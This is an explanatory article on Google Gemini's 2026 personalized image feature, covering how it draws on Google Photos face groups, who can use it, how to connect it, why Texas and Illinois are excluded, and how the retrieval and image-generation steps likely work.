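# Personalized images in Gemini from Google Photos: how the feature works, how to use it and what it does with your data

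## What Google released and what it changed

Personalized image creation is a feature of the Gemini app, Google's AI chatbot. A user types a short request, called a prompt, for a picture of themselves, their family or their dog. Gemini looks for suitable photos in the user's Google Photos library and uses them to make a new image. The image is called personalized because Gemini makes it from the user's connected data as well as the prompt. Google released the feature to paying subscribers in the United States on 16 April 2026 and made it free there on 29 June.

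Google built most of the feature by combining products it already had, some of them years old, and much of its behaviour follows from what those products do.

### The products involved

Google's Gemini app answers questions in text and makes images on request, in a web browser or on Android and iOS phones. The family of AI models that run the app is also called Gemini. The app had 900 million monthly users by May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google makes Gemini’s personalized image generation free for all US users*.

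Google Photos, a backup and management service, stores the pictures. Many people's phones have been copying photos into it for years. If the user turns on the Face Groups setting, it also sorts those photos by who is in them. According to Google's *Set up and manage your face groups*, the software first checks whether a photo contains a face. It then computes a face model, which represents the face as numbers, and uses these models to estimate whether two faces belong to the same person. Photos with very similar faces go into one face group. The software can add a photo to a group even when the face is hidden, for instance because the person wears the same clothes in another picture from about the same time. It also groups pets. Android Authority (2025) describes the result as a set of albums, one for each person or animal, that update automatically.

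A face group has no name until the user adds a label, such as "Riley", "Mum" or, for the user's own face, "Me". Labels are private to the account, so someone who receives a shared photo doesn't see them. Until 2026, labels mostly helped people search their own pictures. Now Gemini can also use them to connect the words "my mum" in a prompt with a particular face.

Personal Intelligence is an opt-in feature that lets Gemini use a person's data from other Google apps to shape its answers. Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president in charge of the Gemini app, announced it in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026). He describes standing in line at a tyre shop without knowing his minivan's tyre size or license plate number. He says Gemini suggested tyres for daily driving and for all-weather conditions, citing family road trips it had found in Google Photos, and read the plate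 number off a picture. The story illustrates both abilities he claims for the feature, finding a specific detail and reasoning across several sources.

Which sources it may use depends on a setting named Connected Apps. In March 2026 the setting offered four connections:

- Google Workspace, which takes in Gmail, Calendar and Drive
- Google Photos, including what Google infers from the pictures
- Search services, which include Search, Maps and Shopping
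- YouTube history

All of them are off until the user turns them on, and a user can connect Photos without connecting Gmail. Sattelberg (2026) reported in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* that this choice has also affected advertising since October, when Google changed what it may do with the data.

The feature makes its images with Nano Banana, Google's family of models for generating and editing images in Gemini. The first model came out in August 2025 and was a great success; heise's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2* describes people uploading photos en masse to turn themselves into miniature figures. A slower and more capable version, Nano Banana Pro, followed in November. Nano Banana 2 arrived on 26 February 2026 and brought many of the Pro version's abilities to a faster model, including consistency, which is useful for family pictures. According to Raisinghani (2026),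 in *Nano Banana 2*, the model can keep the likeness of up to five characters and the appearance of up to 14 objects through one piece of work. It became the Gemini app's standard image model on release, so the April feature used it. Its successor, Nano Banana 3, reached the app on 8 December (Trono and Manzari, 2026, *Introducing Nano Banana 3 and a fresh new image experience in Gemini*).

### One sentence in place of an upload

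In March 2026, Gemini could already make a claymation-style family portrait, but the user had to find and upload a usable photo of each person. An image model uses these reference photos to make the new image show the same people. The user then had to write out who was who, what they should be doing and how the picture should look.

From 16 April, a user with a paid plan who had connected Google Photos and labelled their relatives could type "create a claymation image of me and my family enjoying our favorite activity" without uploading any photos or describing anyone. The prompt is Google's own example, which Thurrott (2026) reported on the day of the release.

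The short prompt leaves out both the faces and the activity. Gemini can find the faces through the labels in Google Photos, but no label records that a family likes sledging, so Gemini has to infer that from the photos or from another connected app. Some prompts need no faces and rely on inference alone. PetaPixel's *Google Now Lets Gemini Generate Images From Your Google Photos* (2026) contrasts an older sort of request for a dream home, which spelled out "my interests are tennis and music", with the new one, "Design my dream home." The user no longer has to describe their interests, but whether the picture includes a tennis court depends on what Gemini has gathered about the user.

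Before April, Gemini could not pull pictures from a connected Google Photos library to generate images. In March, Google's help page for Personal Intelligence still listed image generation among the things the feature did not work with. A subscriber who had connected Google Photos could ask Gemini to find the pictures from her last vacation, but if she then wanted a painting based on one of them, she had to supply the picture and the details herself.

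Before April, Google Photos could already draw people from their face groups and guess at their hobbies. In November 2025 the app gained an editor that accepts requests such as "Remove Riley's sunglasses, open my eyes" and uses the user's face groups to work out what Riley's eyes look like. Marzan (2025), in *6 new things you can do with AI in Google Photos*, also announced personalized templates for US users, such as "create a cartoon of me and my hobbies", which use what Google infers from the photo gallery. The editor needed an open photo to start from and the templates had preset wording, whereas in Gemini the user starts from an empty text box and can ask for anything. Gemini can also base its guesses on email, searches and YouTube as well as photos.

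### The releases from January to June 2026

Google introduced Personal Intelligence first and personalized images three months later. Each time, people who paid got the feature before people who didn't.

| Date in 2026 | What Google released | Who could get it in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Personal Intelligence, as a beta | AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers |
| 17 March | Personal Intelligence in the free Gemini app | Free users |
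| 16 April | Personalized images with Nano Banana 2 | AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers |
| 29 June | Personalized images at no charge | All eligible users |

These are Google's announcement dates, and the features took longer to reach users. In January, Woodward expected the rollout to take a week. In March, Google wrote in *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026) that the feature was only "starting to roll out" to free users of the app. Google planned to release the April update to subscribers over a few days.

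In April, The Next Web's *Google gives Gemini image generation that knows your life* predicted that free users would get personalized images within a few weeks, but it took more than ten weeks. Until then, free users could let Gemini consult their photo libraries to plan a holiday, but not to make images.

Reports disagree about who got the feature in April. Google's three AI plans are, from cheapest to most expensive, AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra. Engadget's *Google expands personalized intelligence to Gemini app image creation* (2026), written at the time of the June release, says only AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers got the spring version. That is almost certainly a mistake, because PetaPixel, Thurrott, Quartz (2026) and heise all included AI Plus in April. These four reports aren't independent, since they all relied on the same Google announcement, but they are still good evidence of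 what Google announced, because several newsrooms are unlikely to have each added the same extra plan. When Google dropped the charge in June, Thurrott's *Google Expands Gemini Personalized Image Creation* again said that the feature had required one of the three plans.

One April article shows how the confusion could arise. The summary box at the top of Android Authority's *Image generation with Gemini and Nano Banana may be about to feel* (2026) lists only Pro and Ultra, but the last paragraph adds AI Plus and concludes that any paying subscriber in the US should be able to try the feature. The shorter list was correct for Personal Intelligence itself in January, before AI Plus went on sale in the United States. 9to5Google (2026) reported that AI Plus arrived there on 27 January, at $3.99 a month for the first two months. A writer relying on the earlier January terms would have left it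 out.

The June release removed the need for a subscription and kept the other conditions. *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users* (Sharon, 2026) says the feature is available to "all eligible users in the U.S.", and eligibility still depended on conditions such as age, account type and, for Google Photos, the state where the user lives. Connecting the apps remained optional. The Next Web reported that free users get a quota of images, after which the app goes back to the original Nano Banana model.

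### Google's reasons, and how much changed

Google presented the feature as a way to avoid writing long prompts. In the April announcement, which Thurrott quotes, the company called finding the right prompt one of the biggest hurdles in making images with AI. Until then, getting a result that felt personal had required a detailed description and a manually uploaded reference photo. In June, Sharon, who manages image generation for the Gemini app, described the aim as "less time explaining and more time creating".

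That reason is believable, since both chores were real, but it is probably not the only one. When Woodward introduced Personal Intelligence in January, he called it "a key differentiator" that users' data is already at Google, so they don't have to send it elsewhere to get personal answers. The Next Web sees this as the commercial point of the image feature too. OpenAI's image generator had been drawing people to ChatGPT, and OpenAI has no comparable store of its users' photos, emails and searches. This is a commentator's interpretation of Google's motives, though Woodward's remark gives it some support.

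Ars Technica's *Gemini can now create personalized AI images* (2026) says the change "essentially streamlines an existing workflow". Users could already give Nano Banana 2 pictures of themselves or others to use in a new image, and connecting Google Photos makes that easier. Ars Technica accepts that more personal data in a prompt generally gives a better result, but is less sure that everyone will want to let an image generator use their photos to get it.

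For the clay portrait, Ars Technica is right. The image model was the same on 15 April as on 16 April, and on both days it worked from reference photos and a request. Someone who uses the old method, picking four sharp, recent photos and saying who is in each, may well get a better portrait than Gemini produces from photos it selects itself. The release saved that person a few minutes. But a parent who wants to amuse a child with a picture of her as a princess, the use that Android Central's *Easy as pie* refers to, might not make the picture at all if it took those extra minutes.

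The description fits less well when the prompt leaves out a detail. In March, a user who asked for a picture of a dream house got tennis and music in it only by mentioning them, and so knew which personal details were in the request. Gemini now supplies such details itself, including some that the user might not have thought of or would not have chosen. Users who uploaded photos also knew which ones Gemini was working from. With Google Photos connected, Gemini chooses from the library, and the user can press "Sources" after the image appears to see which picture it used. If it chose the wrong one, Android Authority notes, the user can pick another from Google Photos.

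## Who can use it and how to connect Google Photos

Adults in the United States with a personal Google account can make personalized images for free, unless they are in Texas or Illinois. They have to connect Google Photos first, and part of the setup is easy to miss because it is in Google Photos rather than in Gemini.

### The requirements

The help page on which Google lists the conditions for Personal Intelligence was already out of date in places by the summer. The March 2026 version asks for Gemini's language to be English and for a paid plan. Google dropped the paid-plan rule in the US that same month for Personal Intelligence, and in June for personalized images. Engadget reported at the end of June that US users could make personalized images in any language Gemini supports, including Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. The remaining conditions appear to stand:

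- Be 18 or over.
- Use a personal Google account, and sign in to Gemini with the same account that holds the photos. Work and school accounts don't qualify, and neither do supervised accounts, which parents manage for their children.
- Turn on Keep Activity, the setting that saves Gemini chats to the account. Gemini can't connect to a photo library while it is off.
- Turn on Face Groups in Google Photos and select your own face. Gemini needs this to match the word "me" in a prompt to a face.
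- Turn on "Estimate missing locations" in Google Photos. The software then guesses where the user took a picture if the file doesn't record the place.

Google probably requires the location setting because the same connection also handles requests to find photos, though a family portrait doesn't seem to need it. Google's *Search for your photos, videos & more with Gemini Apps* includes the example "Show my photos from my most recent trip", which Gemini can't do well if many of the pictures have no location.

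Google doesn't require users to label anyone else, but a user who wants their mother in the picture should label her face group. They have to do this in Google Photos, because Gemini can search by the labels but can't add them.

Personalized images are probably available only to users aged 18 and over, though two news sites put the minimum age at 13. The feature depends on Personal Intelligence, which Google's *Personal Intelligence* page still restricted to adults in September. The Next Web wrote in June that any US user aged 13 or older could use the feature, and Thurrott wrote that people could generate personalized images from 13 but edit them only from 18. Thurrott's distinction is specific enough that it may come from a Google rule about ordinary images. If so, the rule was new, because in April, according to Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, people under 18 with personal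 accounts couldn't make images at all. *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing, transparent backgrounds* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Nano Banana 3, the model Google released in December, is also limited to users aged 18 and over.

Among the other connected apps, Gmail and the rest of Google Workspace need the "Smart features in other Google products" setting, Search services need Web & App Activity, and YouTube needs YouTube History. Someone who connects only Google Photos can ignore these settings.

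### Connecting the library

It makes sense to start in Google Photos, by turning on Face Groups and the location setting and picking out your own face. The rest happens in the Gemini mobile app or at gemini.google.com, where an eligible user should see a card offering Personal Intelligence. Google gives these steps:

1. Tap "Get started".
2. Tap "Connect all" to connect every available app, or "Choose apps" to pick some of them. "Don't connect" leaves them all off.
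3. Follow the instructions on the screen.

If the card doesn't appear, users can connect Google Photos in two other ways. They can ask Gemini to find a photo and include "@Google Photos" in the request. Google says an eligible user whose library isn't connected will then get the option to connect it. They can also use the Connected Apps setting. On a phone, it is under the profile picture, then "Personal Intelligence", then "Connected Apps". In a browser, it is under "Menu" and "Settings & help".

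"Connect all" is quicker, but it gives Gemini access to email, searches and viewing history along with the photos. For a picture of particular people, Google Photos alone should be enough, since it holds both the faces and the labels. The connection also covers what Google infers from the pictures, which gives Gemini some information about hobbies and tastes. The other apps matter more for a prompt such as "design my dream house", where a year of furniture searches might be more useful than any photo. A cautious user could connect Google Photos first and add another app only if the results seem too generic. Users can change the setting at any time.

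Asking Gemini to "show me recent selfies" or to find photos of a relative by name is a useful check before making an image. The results come directly from Google Photos, so if they show the wrong person, the mistake is in the face groups or the labels, and rewording an image prompt won't fix it.

### When the option is missing

If Face Groups is off in Google Photos, Gemini doesn't offer to connect the library, even for an adult in the US who has a free personal account with Keep Activity on. Gemini leaves out the option without showing a reason.

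Her location, age and account all meet the requirements, so the likely cause is the missing face group. *Resolving Gemini's "Connecting Photos" Issue*, a blog post by the software vendor Workalizer, describes a similar problem in Google Photos, where the menu for Gemini features stays hidden if face grouping is off or no face is labelled "Me". That menu is different from the one in the Gemini app, and a vendor's blog is weaker evidence than Google's own instructions, but the two are compatible. Google tells eligible people who don't see the card to connect Google Photos in Connected Apps, and the setup steps include turning on Face Groups and selecting their own face.

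She opens Google Photos, turns on Face Groups, waits for the groups to form, selects her own and labels her sister's. She also checks the location setting. Then she returns to Gemini and asks it to find a photo of herself, which should bring up the option to connect. Google warns that changes to data in a connected app may take days to affect Gemini. If a prompt about her sister fails that evening, it may be better to wait than to change the settings again.

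If Face Groups is already on, a few other causes are worth checking:

- The user is signed in to a work account, or to a different personal account from the one that holds the photos. This is easy to do on a phone with several accounts.
- The user connected Google Photos before Personal Intelligence existed. Google reset those connections when it launched the feature, so they need reconnecting.
- Personal Intelligence is off for that particular chat. The switch is under "Tools", and Gemini remembers the choice for the chat, but a new chat starts with it on.
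- The user is in a Live chat, Gemini's spoken mode, or is using Gemini inside Google Messages. Connected photo libraries don't work in either.

Google also releases features gradually. This was a plausible reason for a missing option in the first weeks of July, but it is a much less likely one in December.

### Availability outside the United States

Google has released Personal Intelligence, the Google Photos connection and personalized images in different sets of countries. This is confusing because the three look like one feature to the user, and a headline about a "global" release may be about only one of them.

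Personal Intelligence is the most widely available feature. By September 2026, Google was offering it as a beta everywhere except the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. The paid-plan requirement lasted longer in some countries than in others. In May, the Indian edition of Google's *Personal Intelligence* page still listed a subscription as a requirement, two months after Google had dropped it for the US app.

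Users can connect Google Photos to Gemini in fewer places. In June, Google listed just over 100 countries and territories, including Japan, India, Australia, Brazil and Mexico. The list excludes Canada, South Korea and every country in the European Union. A Canadian could therefore use Personal Intelligence with Gmail but not with Google Photos.

Making new images from the connected library is the most restricted feature. Sharon announced it in June for eligible users in the United States, and Google's Personal Intelligence page listed the same restriction in September.

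The table shows what this means for an adult who meets the other conditions. The photo connection column comes from Google's June list, the other two columns come from its September page, and the information on the two excluded states comes from Engadget's June report.

| Where the user is | Personal Intelligence | Connecting Google Photos | New images from Google Photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
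| Texas or Illinois | Yes | No | No |
| Japan, India or Australia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canada or South Korea | Yes | No | No |
| Germany or the United Kingdom | No | No | No |

This was probably still the case in December 2026, though Google could have added countries during the autumn. Google's *Release Notes* (2026) for the Gemini app list no release of personalized images outside the United States up to 29 July. But they also omit the American releases of April and June, so the missing entry proves little, and the September page is better evidence.

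Keverenge reports that the December release of Nano Banana 3 is for adult Gemini users around the world. Someone in Tokyo can use the model on photos they upload, but the release doesn't by itself let Gemini take faces from a photo library in countries where Google hasn't released that feature.

### Texas and Illinois

Google's country list includes the United States "except some regions", without naming them. Engadget named Texas and Illinois in June and gave state privacy laws as the reason. Google doesn't seem to have confirmed this.

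Google has confirmed a closely related restriction. In October 2025 the Houston Chronicle reported that people in Texas couldn't get two new functions in Google Photos: Ask Photos, which answers questions about a user's library, and an editor that takes typed or spoken requests. Google replied that editing by request was unavailable in Texas and Illinois and that it was working to bring Ask Photos to more users. According to Android Authority's *Google confirms* (2025), Google's spokesperson didn't explain the exclusion when asked follow-up questions.

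The two states' laws are still the most likely explanation. Both restrict the collection of biometric identifiers, physical measurements that can identify a person, such as a fingerprint or a scan of face geometry. Under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company must first tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. People can sue under the act themselves, for at least $1,000 if the violation was negligent and at least $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional.

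The Texas law, the Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act, also requires a company to inform people and get their consent before it captures such data for a commercial purpose. The consent doesn't have to be written. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalty can reach $25,000 for each violation.

Face grouping is hard to reconcile with rules like these. Google Photos computes face models for the people in a user's pictures, and most of those people never agreed to this, as 9to5Google's *Google confirms ‘Ask Photos’ isn’t available in some states* points out. A user who accepts Google's terms can't consent for the other people in the pictures.

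Google has already paid to settle claims in both Texas and Illinois. In 2022 it settled Rivera v. Google, an Illinois class action over Google Photos. Illinois residents who had appeared in a picture in Google Photos could claim, whether or not they used the service. Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* gives the amount as $200 million, but other accounts of the case give $100 million, which is probably correct.

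The Texas settlement was far larger, at about $1.4 billion, but it covered more than face grouping. It resolved biometric claims about voiceprints as well as faces, along with claims about location tracking and Google's private browsing mode. The timing fits the legal explanation, since Google reached the settlement in May 2025 and launched the new photo editor that August, when its lawyers had good reason to be careful about face data in Texas.

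BGR's *One Of Google Photos' Best AI Features Is Missing* expressed more doubt, because Gemini and Nano Banana still worked in the excluded states. This is a weak objection, because a user who uploads a picture to Nano Banana chooses it and can say who is in it. Google doesn't need to have sorted the user's whole library by face beforehand.

A better objection is that some people in these states apparently have face grouping turned on, and Google would presumably have withdrawn it too if face models were the whole problem. 9to5Google's article is inconsistent on this point, reporting that Google has said face groups are unavailable in Illinois and Texas, but later that users who had the setting on still couldn't get Ask Photos. Perhaps Google will keep offering an old function there but won't build new ones on it. This is a guess, though it would be a reasonable legal precaution.

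It is also unclear how Google decides which state a user is in. 9to5Google refers to the device's location, while Workalizer refers to the region set for the account and the photo library. The option may therefore not appear for a Texan visiting Ohio.

Someone in Houston who wants a clay portrait of his family can still make one the older way, by uploading photos to a prompt, which Google says works even if his library isn't connected. He has to choose the photos and write the description himself, which Gemini would do for a user in Ohio, but he can use the same image model. Since December he has also been able to get up to four versions from one prompt and compare them.

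If he has a Samsung phone running One UI 8.5 or later, Gemini can also connect to Samsung Gallery, the phone's photo app, which may save him some of the searching. Google's list of countries and excluded regions applies only to Google Photos, so the Samsung connection should work in Texas. He could ask Gemini to find the pictures, select the ones he wants and add them to the prompt.

The restriction also shouldn't affect images that don't need faces. Engadget describes it as blocking the connection to Google Photos, not Personal Intelligence as a whole. If he has connected Gmail and Search, "design my dream house" should still produce an image of a house based on his information in those apps.

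## How a short prompt becomes a picture of particular people

The prompt "create a claymation image of me and my family enjoying our favorite activity" doesn't identify anybody. An image model that received only that sentence would make up a family and a pastime. For the picture to show the right people, roughly six things have to happen:

1. Gemini decides that the request calls for personal data.
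2. It works out who "me" and "my family" are.
3. It infers the family's favourite activity.
4. It chooses reference photos.
5. It turns the prompt into a full instruction.
6. The image model makes the picture from the instruction and the photos.

Google has outlined the first two stages and the last one, but has said much less about the stages between them. The order is also partly a guess, since Gemini may carry out several stages at once. Suppose the user is a mother in Ohio who has connected Google Photos and labelled herself, her husband and their two children. The family goes sledging whenever it snows, though she has never written that down.

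### Deciding that the request is personal

According to Google, Gemini first checks whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the prompt. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's technical paper on the feature, gives speed as a reason for this check. Searching personal data takes time, so Gemini skips it for general questions. The user may see the word "Personalizing" while Gemini searches their data for a personal request.

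Both descriptions are about Gemini's answers in general. Image requests probably go through the same check, since Google built the image feature on Personal Intelligence. Google hasn't explained how the check works. The words "me" and "my family" presumably make it easy in this case. "Design a dream house" would be harder, because the user might want a house that suits her or just an attractive one.

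In January, Venkatachary wrote that visual outputs carried "unique risks of inaccuracy" and that Google was testing personal pictures with a small group before releasing them more broadly.

### Matching "me" and "my family" to faces

Gemini can identify the family because Google Photos has already sorted the library by face. Google Photos does this by comparing face models, which are lists of numbers.

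In a made-up example with three numbers per face (real systems use far more), two photos of the mother give (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and a photo of her husband gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.5). The straight-line distance between the mother's two lists is about 0.14, while the distance from her first list to her husband's is about 1.0. If the software groups faces that are less than 0.5 apart, it puts her two photos together and leaves his out.

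A cut-off that is too loose may put two sisters in one group, while one that is too strict may split photos of the same boy at two and at nine into separate groups. Google Photos therefore sometimes shows the user two groups and asks whether they are the same person. The user can answer "Same", "Different" or "Not sure", and Google warns that a merge can't be undone.

Google Photos can tell from the numbers only that several pictures contain the same face, so the user has to say whose face it is. Google's *Label your face group* explains that once she has confirmed her own face group as "me", she can search her library with that word. For other people, Google Photos accepts a relationship as well as a name, according to Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*.

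Google has confirmed that image generation relies on these labels. In The Verge's report on the April release, *Gemini can now pull from Google Photos to generate personalized images*, Peters cites Google spokesperson Elijah Lawal, who said that the labels identify the user, friends and family, and that Nano Banana 2 then creates the image. Engadget's *Gemini can now draw on your Google data to personalize the images* gives a simpler example, "a hand-drawn illustration of mom", in which one label identifies one person.

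"My family" is harder to interpret, because it refers to several people and different users mean different people by it. Google hasn't explained how Gemini decides whom to include, but it confirms that Gemini can search for photos by saved relationship. If the mother has saved her husband and children under their relationships to her, Gemini only has to collect them. If she has labelled them only "Tom", "Riley" and "Ada", Gemini has to work out that they are relatives and not friends.

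According to Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, Google Photos guesses the ages of the people in a user's top face groups and infers "insights related to your life". If a man of about the user's age and two children have appeared in her photos every month for years, they are probably her family, and emails might confirm it. Venkatachary says Gemini 3, the model series behind the feature, can map family relationships, but lists mistaken family roles among its known errors.

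Even with perfect labels, it would be unclear whether the picture should include the grandparents, the dog or a former husband. Users who care who appears can avoid the problem by naming people in the prompt.

### Inferring the favourite activity

No label covers the activity, so Gemini has to find evidence for it. Venkatachary writes that Personal Intelligence retrieves specific details with tool calls.

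A tool call is a short structured request that a language model writes for another program to carry out. Before answering the user, the model might request pictures from Google Photos that contain all four family members. Google Photos runs the search and returns the results, which the model can use to answer or to make another call. In Venkatachary's example, a user wants restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. Gemini searches recent emails for the trip and checks past restaurant reservations to identify what the user loves.

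A keyword search for "hobby" wouldn't find sledging photos, because nobody labels them with that word. Google's retrieval therefore builds on dense retrieval, which uses embeddings. Like face models, embeddings are lists of numbers, but they represent meaning. Software gives similar lists to "children on a sledge" and "family having fun in the snow", although the phrases share no important word. To search, it turns the query into a list and looks for stored items with the closest lists. Venkatachary names Gemini Embeddings, Google's embedding model, as part of the research behind this.

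Google hasn't specified what the search compares when the items are photos. It might use embeddings of the pictures themselves or of text about them. Google Photos has such text for at least some pictures. According to Google's privacy hub, when a user sends feedback about Ask Photos, the report can include a short generated summary of an album and "AI-generated text descriptions" of what is happening in the photos.

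Google Photos could recognise hobbies well before 2026. In *Improved search in Google Photos*, Aspinall (2024) announced that Ask Photos could identify the important people, hobbies and favourite foods in a user's gallery. For instance, it could find out where a family had camped by recognising the camping gear in their photos. Finding a family's favourite activity is harder than finding one they have done, because what people photograph most may not be what they enjoy most. A family that skis for one week a year might take 300 pictures of it and none of the board games they play every Sunday. Connecting other apps may help, since an email receipt or a YouTube search can show an interest that nobody photographed.

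The same prompt should at least give different results for different users. Li's *Gemini app using Personal Intelligence, Photos for tailored Nano Banana generation* reproduces a demonstration in which one claymation prompt produced different pictures for different accounts. The prompt was longer than the advertised one because it also asked for the family to stand in the centre and look straight ahead. The demonstration shows that Gemini adds different details for different people, but not how often the activity pictured is their favourite.

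### Why Gemini can't look at every photo

Gemini needs much of this searching because the library is too big to examine in full for each request. A language model reads its input as tokens, which are small units of text or image, and can work with only a limited number at a time. This limit, called the context window, is one million tokens for Gemini 3.

Google's developer documentation for the Gemini 3 models puts an image at 1,120 tokens by default and 280 at the lowest level of detail. For an illustrative library of 20,000 photos, that gives:

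- At the default level: 20,000 × 1,120 = 22.4 million tokens, about 22 times the window
- At the lowest level: 20,000 × 280 = 5.6 million tokens, more than five times the window

The window has room for 50 tokens per photo. At the default level, it would hold about 890 photos and nothing else. The calculation also leaves out email. Venkatachary writes that a user's emails and photos together often exceed the window "by orders of magnitude".

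Google's answer is context packing, which Venkatachary describes as identifying and synthesizing the right pieces of information and putting them into the model's working memory. For the mother in Ohio, the system might keep a dozen photos and replace 400 others with a note such as "the family has gone sledging every winter since 2019". That note would take perhaps 15 tokens, while the 400 photos would take 448,000. The note is invented, and Google hasn't published a real example of packed context.

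Gemini can't use a detail that the note leaves out. If the note doesn't mention that the younger child stopped coming two winters ago, its sentence about sledging is still true but the picture will be wrong. Even with a larger context window, Gemini would need to be selective. Venkatachary describes a constant trade-off between speed and quality, and someone who has asked for a funny picture probably won't wait while a model processes 20,000 photos.

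### Choosing the reference photos

Once Gemini has a list of people and an activity, it needs pictures that show what the people look like. Google's April announcement, which Li quotes, confirms that Gemini uses "actual images of you and your loved ones" and not just descriptions of them. It also refers to an image being "auto-selected".

Google hasn't published its criteria for choosing reference photos. A sensible system would prefer sharp, well-lit and fairly recent photos in which the face is large and turned towards the camera. It would also have to discard photos that Google Photos added to the face group because of the person's clothes. Those photos help someone find every picture from a beach holiday, but a photo of the back of a child's head doesn't show what her face looks like.

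Recent photos matter most for the children. A seven-year-old's face group may go back to her birth, and a good portrait from three years ago would produce a clay figure of a four-year-old.

Gemini also has to choose between group photos and portraits. One picture of all four people would save space and show their relative heights, but each face would be small. Separate portraits show the faces more clearly and make it easier to specify which photo belongs to which person. Google hasn't said which kind Gemini tends to use, or whether it crops group photos first.

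The Google Photos editor that Marzan announced already looks people up in their face groups for single edits. Making a family portrait requires the same kind of lookup for several people at once, as well as putting them in a scene that may not exist in any photo.

### Writing the full instruction

The request sent to the image model has to make sense without the rest of the photo library. Google's developer guide *Nano Banana image generation* shows how a program sends the model a list containing text and one or more images. In one example, the text asks for a picture of "my cat" in a fancy restaurant and comes with a photo of the cat, so the request needs no other information about the cat's owner.

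The mother's request probably reaches the image model in a similar form, perhaps as "Four clay figures sledging down a snowy hill. The woman is the person in images 1 and 2, the man is in images 3 and 4, the girl is in image 5 and the boy is in image 6." That wording is a guess, because Google's announcement says only that Gemini can "automatically fill in the blanks".

Gemini may not write a separate instruction. Google built Nano Banana 2 on a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the image model might be able to interpret the original prompt and the packed context itself. Lawal says the labels identify the people and the image model then creates the picture, which is compatible with either arrangement.

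When a picture comes out wrong, the user has to guess whether Gemini misunderstood the activity or the image model drew it badly. If a separate instruction exists, it would show which happened, but the user sees only her short prompt, the picture and the sources.

### How the image model keeps a likeness

Nano Banana 2 can draw the family without any training on their faces. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026), which uses the model's formal name, describes it as natively multimodal. It takes in text and images and produces images. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the part that renders the picture as undisclosed.

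In models of this type, the reference photos become tokens and go into the context window with the words. As the model generates the new picture, it can refer back to the photos repeatedly, much as it does to the word "snowy". Developers typically train such models on many examples of the same person or object in different scenes. The model learns to carry an appearance over from one picture to another, and can then do this with a face that was not in its training data.

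Making the picture doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The mother's neighbour could use the same model a second later with another set of photos. What Google may later use for training is a separate question.

Until a few years ago, getting a good likeness usually meant changing the model. The best-known method is DreamBooth, which Ruiz and colleagues, mostly at Google Research, published in 2022. They took three to five photos of one subject, such as a particular dog, and continued training an image model on them, with captions that joined a rare word to the type of subject, as in "a [rare word] dog". Afterwards, a prompt containing the rare word produced that dog, for example on a beach or in the style of a famous painter.

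Training on so few pictures can damage what the model learned earlier, so that every dog it draws starts to look like the one in the photos. Ruiz and colleagues reduced this problem by also training the model on pictures of other dogs, which the original model had generated. Training took about five minutes on one specialised chip and produced an altered copy of the model for the user.

Training on four family members one after another would therefore take about 20 minutes before the first picture appeared, and training would have to be repeated if one of them grew a beard. DeepLearning.AI reports that Nano Banana 2 takes four to six seconds per image. With that model, showing the beard only requires a newer reference photo. A service with hundreds of millions of users could hardly keep a separate model for each family.

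The model has only the few reference photos it receives, so if they all show the father in a hat, it has to invent his hair. Claymation adds another difficulty because it removes the skin and most of the fine detail that make a face recognisable. The model then has to keep the person recognisable mainly through the hair, glasses, build and shape of the face.

### Documented limits, and the newer models

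Nano Banana 2's limit of five characters and 14 objects is separate from its limit on input images, which Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)* gives as 14 per prompt. With four people, Gemini could supply three photos of each and have two left for the sledge and the hill. At 1,120 tokens each, 14 photos come to 15,680 tokens, well within the 131,072 input tokens that Google Cloud allows.

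These limits are for developers, and the Gemini app may use lower ones. Google Cloud notes that the figures of five and 14 vary "by product and surface". A user can still ask for a picture of seven relatives, but Google does not promise that more than five of them will look right.

Nano Banana 2 can generate images from 512 pixels to 4K, but in April the Gemini app offered downloads only at 2K for subscribers and 1K for free users. A square 1K picture is 1,024 pixels wide. Four people side by side would each get about 250 pixels of that width, and a face might be 100 pixels across, which doesn't leave much detail for a likeness.

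Google has since released two newer versions. By October, Google recommended Nano Banana 2.1 for new projects in its developer guide and described Nano Banana 2 as the previous generation. Nano Banana 3 followed on 8 December. The same day, Google (2026) announced it for Google Flow, a tool for making images and video, with support for up to 14 reference images.

| Model | Resolution | What Google says about keeping a likeness |
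|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 (February 2026) | 512 pixels to 4K | Up to five characters and 14 objects |
| Nano Banana 2.1 (in use by October 2026) | 1K, 2K and 4K | More consistent than Nano Banana 2 over repeated edits |
| Nano Banana 3 (December 2026) | 1K or 2K, with enlargement up to 8K | Up to 14 reference images in Flow |

Nano Banana 3 generates images at 1K or 2K and Google then upscales them, so the 8K figure doesn't mean that the model draws faces in more detail. Keverenge points out that Nano Banana 2.1 could already generate at up to 4K. Consistency is probably more important than resolution for a family picture. In *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*, Alessio and Segaran (2026) promise consistent characters and edits that hold up over several rounds, so changing the colour of the sledge should be less likely to change the father's face.

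Personalized images probably use Nano Banana 3 now, but Google doesn't seem to have confirmed it. The last official statement about the feature's model is from June, when Sharon referred to "Nano Banana" without a version. Trono and Manzari have since announced Nano Banana 3's arrival in the app. When Nano Banana 2 came out in February, Raisinghani wrote that it would replace the existing image model throughout the app. If Google did the same with Nano Banana 3 in December, personalized images switched to it too.

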